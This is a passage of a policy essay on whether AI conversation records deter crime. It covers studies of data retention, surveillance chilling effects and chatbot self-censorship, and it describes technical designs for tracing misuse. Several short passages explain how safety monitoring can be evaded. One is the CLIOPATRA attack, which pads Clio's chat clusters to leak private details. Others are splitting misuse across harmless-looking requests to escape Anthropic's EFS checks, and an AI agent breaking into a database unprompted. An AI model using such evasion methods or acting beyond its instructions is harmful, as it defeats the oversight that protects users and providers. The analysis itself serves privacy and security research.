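Germany provides a test of whether stored records help police solve crimes. From 2008, a law made telecommunications companies keep nearly all traffic data for six months, even for customers who were not suspected of anything. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down the law in March 2010 (*Data retention in its present form is unconstitutional*, 2010). The Federal Office of Justice then commissioned the Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law to study whether losing the data had left gaps in protection.

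The resulting study, *Schutzlücken durch Wegfall der Vorratsdatenspeicherung* (Albrecht, Brunst and colleagues, 2011), examined clearance rates (the share of recorded crimes that police count as solved) from 1987 to 2010. An English version of its conclusions (Max Planck Institute, 2022) reports no change in these rates that retention or its end could explain, even for computer crime. Switzerland, which had retained data for about ten years, did not have systematically higher rates than Germany. Police had also listed killings that they said would be difficult or impossible to solve without the data, but they had since solved most of them.

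National clearance rates are too crude to rule out a benefit, though. If police record six million crimes a year and retained data helps them solve another 6,000, the clearance rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. The study also describes its data as very uncertain. Retention lasted barely two years, and a temporary court order had already restricted police access for most internet offences.

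The investigators the researchers interviewed, however, said companies regularly refused to match IP addresses to customers, which left numerous internet cases unsolved. One compared the internet to road traffic without licence plates. The interviews deserve more weight for AI misuse than the national figures, because an IP address is often the only link between an account and a person. They support keeping IP addresses for a limited time, but not keeping everything people write.

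In 2012 *Der Spiegel* suggested that the study was the report the justice ministry had wanted. The Max Planck Institute's press release *Schutzlücken durch den Wegfall der Vorratsdatenspeicherung* (2012) rejected that impression as false. The European Parliament's research service later reached a similar conclusion to the institute's, finding no direct correlation between retention laws and crime statistics, according to Patrick Breyer's *Study*. Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, campaigned against retention.

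Clearance rates show whether police catch more offenders, not whether fewer people offend. Maennig and Wilhelm (2023), in *Crime Prevention Effects of Data Retention Policies*, looked at offending, using crime rates from 147 regions in 12 European countries between 2000 and 2019. Countries introduced retention in different years, and some later cancelled it. For each region that adopted the policy, the researchers compared its change in crime with the change in regions that hadn't yet adopted it:

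effect = (ln C₁ − ln C₀) with retention − (ln C₁ − ln C₀) without retention

C₀ is the crime rate before the law and C₁ the rate after it. The estimates in the table are also adjusted for income, unemployment and other differences. An asterisk marks those that are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

| Years since the change | All crime, law introduced | Property crime, law introduced | All crime, law cancelled | Property crime, law cancelled |
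|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.1%* | −0.9%* | +2.0% | +4.1% |
| 1 | −4.9% | −3.6%* | +4.1% | +8.3% |
| 2 | −8.3% | −8.2% | +4.3% | +8.9% |
| 3 | −9.7% | −7.3%* | +3.8%* | +9.6% |

They found no reliable effect on violent crime. Cancelling the law seemed to affect fraud even more than property crime, but too few countries had published cybercrime figures for an analysis.

Maennig and Wilhelm's result is the best evidence that keeping records about everyone can deter crime, but it is fragile. The standard statistical method gave the opposite result, with property crime 4.6% higher a year after a law took effect. Maennig and Wilhelm have good reason to distrust that method, which can give badly wrong results when countries adopt a law at different times and respond to it differently. Still, a result that changes sign with the method needs confirmation. They also calculate the uncertainty as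 if each region were a separate test, but each law covered a whole country and there were only 12 countries, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

The timing is also odd, because offenders apparently took at least a year to react to a new law but reacted to its cancellation in the same year. Court rulings may have attracted more attention than the original laws, or something else may have changed at the same time.

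The two studies don't necessarily conflict. In University of Hamburg's *The Impact of Data Retention on Crime* (2026), Maennig says that clearance rates rose only slightly and that fear of getting caught explains most of the effect. If so, offenders feared the records more than the results justified. Nagin's point about experience implies that this fear should fade as offenders find that little has changed, and Maennig accepts that the effect may not last.

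### What people stopped reading after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency, which revealed how much internet data the agency was collecting. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney tested whether the disclosures deterred people from lawful reading. According to The Next Web (2016), Penney counted monthly views of Wikipedia articles on 48 topics that the US Department of Homeland Security says it tracks on social media, such as al-Qaeda, jihad and Nigeria. Monthly views rose from 2.2 million to 3 million in the 16 months before the disclosures, then fell below 2 million afterward.

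Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016) puts the drop at nearly 30%, while Common Dreams (2016) reports 20%. Different baselines may explain the difference. A fall to 2 million is 33% from 3 million, but 23% from 2.6 million, the middle of the earlier range.

Readers may have been distracted rather than afraid. Stories about surveillance dominated the news for months and could have drawn attention away from terrorism, according to an article reposted by Strategic Study India (2016). The Boston Marathon bombing, two months before the disclosures, had probably also raised the earlier figures. But Penney found that views fell further for the topics that survey respondents considered most sensitive, and distraction wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. Fear therefore probably explains some of the drop, though perhaps much less than the full 30%.

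Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied the same disclosures using Google search data, and reported that people searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government. This makes it less likely that a quirk of Wikipedia explains the earlier finding. However, both studies depend on a single event, so it is hard to separate the effect of fear from the effects of everything else that happened that summer.

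### What people withhold from chatbots

People ask chatbots questions that they find hard to ask anyone else. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, found that 18% of Americans (nearly 50 million people) use chatbots for health information they are uncomfortable talking about. Respondents to a survey for Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) also mentioned legal issues and political beliefs too controversial to share with others.

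Many people keep asking chatbots about sensitive subjects despite their worries. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025). Although 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT, 35% their finances and 13% legal matters. Fear could explain the lower figure for legal matters, but most people also have fewer legal questions than health questions.

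An embarrassing subject alone seems to deter few people from using a chatbot. In *LLMs for health*, Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026) asked 1,388 Dutch adults to imagine consulting a chatbot about a medical condition. On a five-point scale, their average intention to use the chatbot was 2.83 for less sensitive conditions and 2.75 for more sensitive ones. Sensitivity had no significant effect on how much they were willing to reveal. But the situations were imagined, and none of the questions was likely to attract police attention.

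Legal risk appears to matter much more. Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, interviewed 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Fifteen had withheld information, and one had wanted to ask about miscarriage but didn't. Most were fairly relaxed about topics other than abortion. But six participants in states that ban abortion said they would avoid asking a chatbot about it because of the legal risk, while two had asked or would ask. Even in states where abortion is legal, four said they wouldn't ask, some because they feared legal consequences and others because they trusted other sources more.

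Withholding details also makes the answers worse. One participant described giving general information and getting general information in return. Another, in a state where abortion is legal, told Gemini her exact symptoms during an abortion at home to find out how much bleeding was dangerous. Someone too afraid to ask that question could die because she didn't know when to get help.

Eighteen interviews can't show how common this fear is. The researchers also recruited only people who already used chatbots for these questions, so they missed anyone who was too afraid to do so.

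People also write differently when they know who might read their prompts. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 245 people in South Korea who shared chatbot accounts and interviewed 36. Users who knew that others could see their chats changed their behavior, for example by avoiding sensitive subjects. The effect of police access could well be weaker, because a detective who may never ask for the chat history is a less immediate worry than a friend who may open it tomorrow.

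Surveys that ask people what they would do in future probably exaggerate the deterrent effect. The German campaign group freiheitsfoo (2025) cites a 2022 YouGov poll in which 45% of Germans said they would forgo phone or email contact with a marriage counsellor, psychotherapist or rehab clinic if companies retained everyone's communications data. Tran and colleagues' results show that people's actions can differ greatly from their stated concerns.

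Providers could measure the effect directly by checking whether questions about abortion or criminal law became less common after the Maine warrant to OpenAI became public in October 2025. None appears to have published such a comparison.

### Casual offenders and frightened users

Tracing is most likely to deter casual offenders, such as a student tempted to make a fake nude of a classmate. They have a lot to lose, little experience of evading the police and probably no plan for hiding. Tracing is less likely to deter organised groups, who know from experience that they can return and who can also switch to downloadable models. It is also unlikely to deter someone planning an attack they don't expect to survive.

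Casual offenders have much in common with frightened lawful users. Nagin observed that people who have never offended see a higher risk of punishment than experienced offenders do, so a general warning will most influence people who have done nothing wrong. Someone asking about abortion in Texas may also have more to fear from a mistaken trace than a scammer abroad has from a correct one.

Because lawful users usually far outnumber offenders, a small effect on them could involve more people than a large effect on offenders. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 100,000 casually misuse it. A prominent notice that the company can trace every conversation stops 30% of the misusers, but makes 1% of everyone else give up a question they needed to ask. That is 30,000 misusers stopped and about a million questions abandoned, or roughly 33 for each misuser stopped. The notice might still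 be worthwhile if most of the million can find an answer elsewhere, since one abusive picture can hurt its victim for years. It would be much harder to justify if many of the abandoned questions were about dangerous symptoms.

A company could reduce this harm by warning people only when they ask for something harmful. If its filter wrongly showed the warning to 0.1% of lawful users, about 100,000 would see it instead of all 100 million. The student would still learn about the risk when it mattered, while someone asking about abortion would normally not see the warning.

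Public opinion also favours narrow rules. In a March 2026 poll by the Angus Reid Institute (2026), 32% of Canadians wanted to require AI companies to report "potentially illegal" activity, while 45% wanted to require reports only of illegal activity. El Shennawy (2026) describes a survey of subscribers to the Canadian news site The Logic in which 77% supported mandatory reports of suspected imminent violence, although nearly all respondents had doubts about trusting the companies with their privacy.

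Narrow warnings won't reassure people who fear a subpoena, because their concern is that the records exist at all. To test what would, Tran and colleagues showed each participant 30 short scenarios in which someone shared the participant's ChatGPT conversations. Asking for consent, anonymizing the data and removing personal details made the sharing more acceptable. Whether the recipient was a hospital or a government agency had no detectable effect, nor did a purpose such as fighting terrorism. A promise to use identifiable chats only against serious criminals may therefore do little to stop people from censoring themselves. Deleting the chats quickly would probably do more, but the student would then also know that the evidence will soon be gone.

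## Technical limits on who can be traced, and by whom

A company's promise to trace only serious criminals gives users little protection if the company breaks it or a new law overrides it. Several designs replace part of that promise with a technical limit, by keeping from the company the conversation, the name or the key it would need to trace someone.

### Logs that the customer keeps

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which Anthropic announced in September 2026, hides business customers' conversations from Anthropic's staff. It is meant for companies that couldn't accept Anthropic's 30-day logs. The customer keeps its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software checks a rolling window of this traffic for signs of stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons.

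When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. According to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), the case contains no prompts or responses, and neither Anthropic's nor the cloud company's staff can read the conversations behind it.

This works well if the customer is the victim. Suppose a thief uses a hospital's API key to look for flaws in other companies' servers. The hospital gets an alert about the unusual traffic, reads its own logs and cancels the key. In the same way, an employer could catch a dishonest employee or an AI agent that broke into a database without being instructed to.

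Anthropic says that flags go directly to the customer and mentions no copy for itself. A front company set up for fraud would therefore learn that it had been flagged, and could delete the logs. Anthropic can probably still act on blatant requests. For customers who have zero data retention until EFS reaches them, Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that real-time classifiers and enforcement apply to all traffic, and that Anthropic may withdraw the arrangement in response to misuse. But a front company could escape those checks by spreading its work over many harmless-looking requests. The main protection is that only eligible organisations can use EFS, since few fraudsters could pass for a large bank.

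OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, deals better with dishonest customers. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. But OpenAI can't check whether the alert is correct unless the customer shares the conversations. A law firm that the software wrongly flagged might have to choose between losing its account and revealing its clients' secrets.

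OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a specific customer on particular models, if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read the conversations its classifiers flag, while other customers' conversations stay private. But OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand, which would give a customer who is misusing the models time to leave.

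Individuals get neither kind of protection. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that the June retention policy still applies to Anthropic's non-enterprise subscribers. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes OpenAI's promise as one to enterprise customers. EFS would be hard to extend to individuals because it relies on a security team separate from the person under suspicion, and someone who used a personal account for fraud would be the only person to receive the alert.

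Employees of a company that uses EFS gain privacy from Anthropic but not from their employer, which holds all their prompts and decides who may read them. Police can also serve the employer with a warrant.

EFS has been in public beta since November. Anthropic doesn't charge for it, but customers who store the data themselves pay their cloud company for storage and data transfers. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that EFS customers can't submit new batches of requests, and that the arrangement doesn't cover uploaded files or the tool that runs code.

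Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic hasn't said how long the rolling window is, so customers can't tell how slowly an attacker would have to work to escape notice. Anthropic says it may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, even under zero data retention. That is hard to reconcile with Pogorelec's account that Anthropic keeps no copy once the data has reached the customer's storage.

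### Looking at groups of chats

A provider that does store conversations can limit what its own analysts see. Anthropic's Clio system uses AI to summarise how people use Claude. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which describes an attack on the system, sets out its main steps:

1. A model extracts the main features of each chat and leaves out personal details.
2. Software groups similar chats, and a model describes each group.
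3. The system discards small groups, such as those with fewer than 50 chats.
4. Another model grades each description for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5.

*Clio* (2024) reports that an analysis of millions of conversations uncovered automated spam from multiple accounts. The Clio system is therefore mature enough for large-scale use, and it can reveal a coordinated campaign before anyone reads an individual's chats. But to close the spammers' accounts, Anthropic must be able to trace the group back to its members. The company still holds just as many chats, although fewer people need to read them.

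The privacy protection can also fail. *CLIOPATRA* extracted private information from 39% of the chats it targeted. An attacker can help a group reach its minimum size by writing dozens of similar chats. If 49 of the 50 chats in a group about a rare illness come from the attacker, the description may reveal details of the one real patient. The attacker would need to see the descriptions, so restricting access to them helps.

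### Names that several custodians must agree to reveal

EFS and Clio restrict who can read conversations, but the provider still knows whose account is whose. A group signature hides the user's name from the provider but leaves a way to recover it. David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced the idea in *Group Signatures* (1991) with the example of an office printer. The printer checks that users belong to the right department without identifying them, but if someone prints far too much, the director can find out whom to bill.

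The same idea could work for AI requests. Suppose a customer called Ana wants to use a chatbot:

1. **Join.** Ana shows her passport to an issuer, such as a bank. Her phone picks a secret number, and the issuer certifies it without learning it.
2. **Sign.** For each request, the phone encrypts Ana's name so that only appointed custodians can read it. It also attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the statement is that the phone holds a valid certificate and that the encrypted name matches it.
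3. **Verify.** The AI provider checks the proof and answers the request. It sees the prompt, a valid member and an encrypted name. The encryption looks different each time, so it doesn't connect Ana's requests.
4. **Open.** If the prompt turns out to be part of an extortion scheme, the provider sends the encrypted name and its evidence to the custodians. They decrypt the name and prove that they did so correctly, which stops them from substituting someone else's.

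A single custodian would simply take over the provider's power to identify everyone. Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) offers a way to divide that power. To split a key s among five custodians so that any three can use it, the software picks two random numbers, a and b, and forms the curve

f(x) = s + ax + bx²

Each custodian receives one point on the curve. Three points determine the curve, including its value at x = 0, which is the key, s. Two custodians who combine their points learn nothing about s, because every possible value of s fits some curve through those points. In modern versions, each custodian does part of the decryption separately, so nobody has to assemble the key.

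Suppose each custodian mistakenly approves 10% of unjustified requests. With one custodian, 10% of those requests would expose a user. If three of five must approve and their mistakes are independent, the probability is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or about 0.9%. The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four or five custodians make the mistake.

The custodians' mistakes probably won't be independent, because all five will read the same police statement. A false statement that fools one of them may well fool them all. The table compares independent mistakes with two other cases, in which half or all of each custodian's mistakes come from a cause that affects all five. The last column assumes that each custodian independently refuses 10% of justified requests.

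| Approvals needed | Unjustified request succeeds: independent mistakes | Half shared | All shared | Justified request succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 5.1% | 10% | 99.1% |
| All five | 0.001% | 5.0% | 10% | 59% |

If five custodians all make the same mistakes, they are no safer than one. Requiring all five to agree hardly helps even when they share only half their mistakes, and it would block about two in five justified requests. The choice of custodians therefore matters more than their number. A court, a privacy regulator and a civil liberties group in three different countries are less likely to make the same mistake than five government offices.

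A law can also put the same pressure on every custodian at once. Parliament might set up the system for cases of terrorism and child abuse, then order the custodians to reveal names in cases of tax evasion or unlawful protest. Such a system might also have little independence. Under the Clipper chip programme of 1993, the US government wanted phones to use encryption whose keys it could recover, with each key split between two agencies of the executive branch. The cryptographer Matt Blaze found a way to use the encryption while defeating the key recovery, and the programme never gained wide use.

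Custodians could partly protect users from future laws by replacing their keys every month and destroying the old ones. A law passed in June couldn't then expose a request from January. But this protection works only if at least three of the five really destroy their shares, and it would prevent police from tracing a fraud discovered months later.

Group signatures take little computing power. In *Short Group Signatures* (2004), Boneh, Boyen and Shacham described signatures under 200 bytes, or about two lines of text. Security chips in many computers support a related method, direct anonymous attestation, which lets a chip prove that it is genuine without identifying itself. Unlike with group signatures, no custodian can reveal which chip it was. No large AI provider appears to use group signatures for customers' requests. Most of the expense would be in paying the custodians and checking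 identities when people join. The issuer's passport records could also leak, like any other company's.

Hiding the connection between Ana's requests also makes misuse harder to detect. If a provider can't tell that three requests came from one person, it won't notice that together they amount to extortion. Ana's phone could use the same pseudonym for a month, but then the provider could use a month of her writing to guess who she is.

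### Banning people without learning their names

A provider that wants only to keep an abuser out doesn't need a name. With an anonymous credential, a user proves a fact, such as having passed an identity check, without revealing who they are. The credential can also give the user a fixed pseudonym at each service. If x is the secret number in Ana's credential, her phone computes

pseudonym = F(x, service)

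where F always gives the same random-looking result for the same inputs. If a provider bans Ana's pseudonym, she can't return under a new one, because her credential always produces the same result there. A different provider would see an unrelated pseudonym.

Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024) develop this idea in *Personhood Credentials*. They want issuers to give each person at most one credential and to prevent anyone from linking a person's pseudonyms across services, even if the issuer and the services collude. This would make it much harder to open thousands of false accounts.

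Such a credential might have stopped the Tumbler Ridge attacker from opening a second ChatGPT account after her ban. But OpenAI would have had no name to give the police, even if its staff had decided to report her. Blocking users without identifying them therefore suits spam and excessive use much better than threats of violence, because a banned user can still attack people.

A pseudonym also lets the provider link everything a user does under it. Tsang, Au and colleagues removed this weakness in *Blacklistable Anonymous Credentials* (2007). In their design, each session leaves a ticket containing a random number r and the value t = H(r)ˣ, where H is a hash function and x is the user's secret. To ban the user, the provider puts the ticket on a public list. Everyone who wants to log in must then prove, without revealing their own x, that it would not produce the t of any ticket on the list.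 Only a banned user fails, and the provider never learns which earlier sessions were theirs.

The drawback is that each login requires checking a proof about every ticket on the list, so 100,000 banned tickets mean 100,000 checks per login. *SNARKBlock* (Rosenberg, Maller and Miers, 2022) reduced the server's work so that it grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Both designs are research systems.

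Personhood credentials already exist outside AI services. World, a project that Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises and issues a credential that gives each person a separate pseudonym for each app. Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data in Spain in 2024, but it had verified more than ten million people by 2025. People can still sell or lend their credentials. A mistaken ban also does more harm if everyone has only one credential, so the provider would need to let banned users appeal under their pseudonyms.

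### Paying for AI without an account

Even a perfect credential won't hide a user's name if they pay by card. In the early 1980s, Chaum proposed the blind signature as a solution. It lets a company sell a token and later accept it without knowing which buyer it came from.

Ana's phone picks a serial number m and a random number r. It disguises m by multiplying it by rᵉ, where e is part of the company's public key. The company charges Ana, then signs the disguised number by raising it to its secret power d:

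(m × rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ × r (mod N)

The company chose e, d and N so that raising r to the power e and then to the power d gives r again. Ana's phone divides by r and is left with mᵈ, a valid signature on the serial number m, which the company has never seen. When she spends the token, the company can check the signature and confirm that nobody has used m before, but it can't tell which sale the token came from.

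This technology is in wide use. The internet company Cloudflare accepts such tokens in place of the puzzles that tell people from bots, and the search company Kagi offers them to paying subscribers. Apple introduced single-use tokens with blind signatures for its AI service, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. A relay run by another company hides the user's IP address, and Apple designed the servers to delete each request after answering it. This shows that a large company can run an AI service without being able to trace its users. However, Apple also cannot find patterns of misuse across requests. That loss matters less for summarising emails than it would for a model that can hack into banks.

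In *ZK API Usage Credits* (2026), Davide Crapis and Vitalik Buterin extend anonymous payment to commercial language models. A user deposits money once, then sends many paid requests that the provider can't connect with the deposit or with one another. Each request uses a numbered ticket, and anyone who uses the same ticket twice reveals their secret key. For each request, the user's software computes

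y = k + ax

where k is the secret key, a depends on the ticket, and x depends on the request. One pair of x and y reveals nothing about k. If the user spends the same ticket on two requests, the provider has two points on the same line and can work out where the line starts. For example, if the points are (2, 13) and (5, 22), the slope is 3 and the key is 13 − 3 × 2 = 7. The provider can then claim the cheater's deposit.

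This disclosure doesn't need a custodian's approval, and a law could not easily widen it, because honest users never create the second point. But it works only for offences that software can detect by calculation, such as spending a ticket twice. Software can't calculate that a polite email was the start of a romance scam. For breaches of a provider's usage rules, Crapis and Buterin suggest a second deposit that the provider can destroy but not keep, which removes the financial motive for false accusations. The scheme remains a proposal, and users would have to trust the provider to judge which requests broke the rules.

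None of these designs hides what Ana types from a provider that reads and stores it. Suppose she mentions that she lives in a town of 20,000 people, has a job that one in 1,000 of them does, and was born in March. About 20 people in the town have that job, and probably only one or two of them were born in March. Anonymous access therefore protects people best if the provider also deletes their conversations quickly.

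### Tracing only what a recipient reports

Tracing can also begin with the person who receives something harmful. *Traceback for End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (Tyagi, Miers and Ristenpart, 2019) describes a system designed to let a messaging company find the source of a harmful message that people have forwarded many times, without being able to read anyone's messages until a recipient reports one.

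Suppose Ana writes a message to Ben, who forwards it to Cara:

1. Ana's app creates a random key and sends it to Ben with the message. The company stores a small encrypted record that only this key can unlock, marking Ana's message as an original.
2. When Ben forwards the message, his app creates a second key for Cara. The company stores another record, which contains the first key encrypted with the second.
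3. If Cara reports the message, she gives the company its text and the second key. The company unlocks Ben's record, finds the first key, and uses it to reach Ana's record.

If nobody reports the message, the company has only records that it can't unlock. A large company could easily store them. WhatsApp said in 2020 that it carried about 100 billion messages a day, so if each record took up 100 bytes, a day's records would need 10 terabytes. The researchers built prototypes, but no major messaging service is known to have adopted the system. Since 2016, Facebook has used a simpler, related system that lets recipients report encrypted messages in a way that proves what the sender wrote, but doesn't trace forwarded messages back to their source.

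An AI company could attach a similar record to each output. If a woman received a fake nude picture of herself, reporting it would unlock the account identifier for that picture alone. This would work best if the same company ran both the image generator and the platform where people shared the pictures, as with Grok and X, because its software could keep the record attached. Taking a screenshot or pasting a scam message into an email would lose the record. A watermark containing an encrypted identifier could survive some of these changes, but would bring back the risks of decoding errors and forgery.

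The recipient also may not know which AI company to contact. *CredID* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a trusted third party give each company a secret identifier to use in its watermark. To trace a text, the third party sends it to the companies with a table of possible marks. Each company reports how well the marks fit, and the third party picks the best match. The mark identifies only the company, and the companies don't send users' prompts to the third party when they generate text, so a victim's report could reach the right provider without a central database of users. But every participating company would see the text under investigation, which could be a serious problem if it contained intimate details. *CredID* tests the method on open-weight models, not in a commercial service.

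The source a trace finds may also be innocent. If Ana copied the message from a website, she is only the first person who sent it on that platform. *Fighting Fake News in Encrypted Messaging with the Fuzzy Anonymous Complaint Tally System* (Liu, Roche and colleagues, 2022) proposes waiting until many people complain about a message before tracing it. This makes sense for a rumour that reaches thousands of people, but not for a scam message with one victim.

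The greater danger is that governments will demand the same ability for their own purposes. India's 2021 internet rules require large messaging services to be able to identify the first sender of a message in India if a court or the government orders it. The rules limit such orders to serious offences, but these include offences against public order. WhatsApp challenged the requirement in court, arguing that it would break the privacy of encrypted messages. Even without a new law, anyone who receives a message can report it, so an undercover officer in a protest group could report a message to find out who wrote it.
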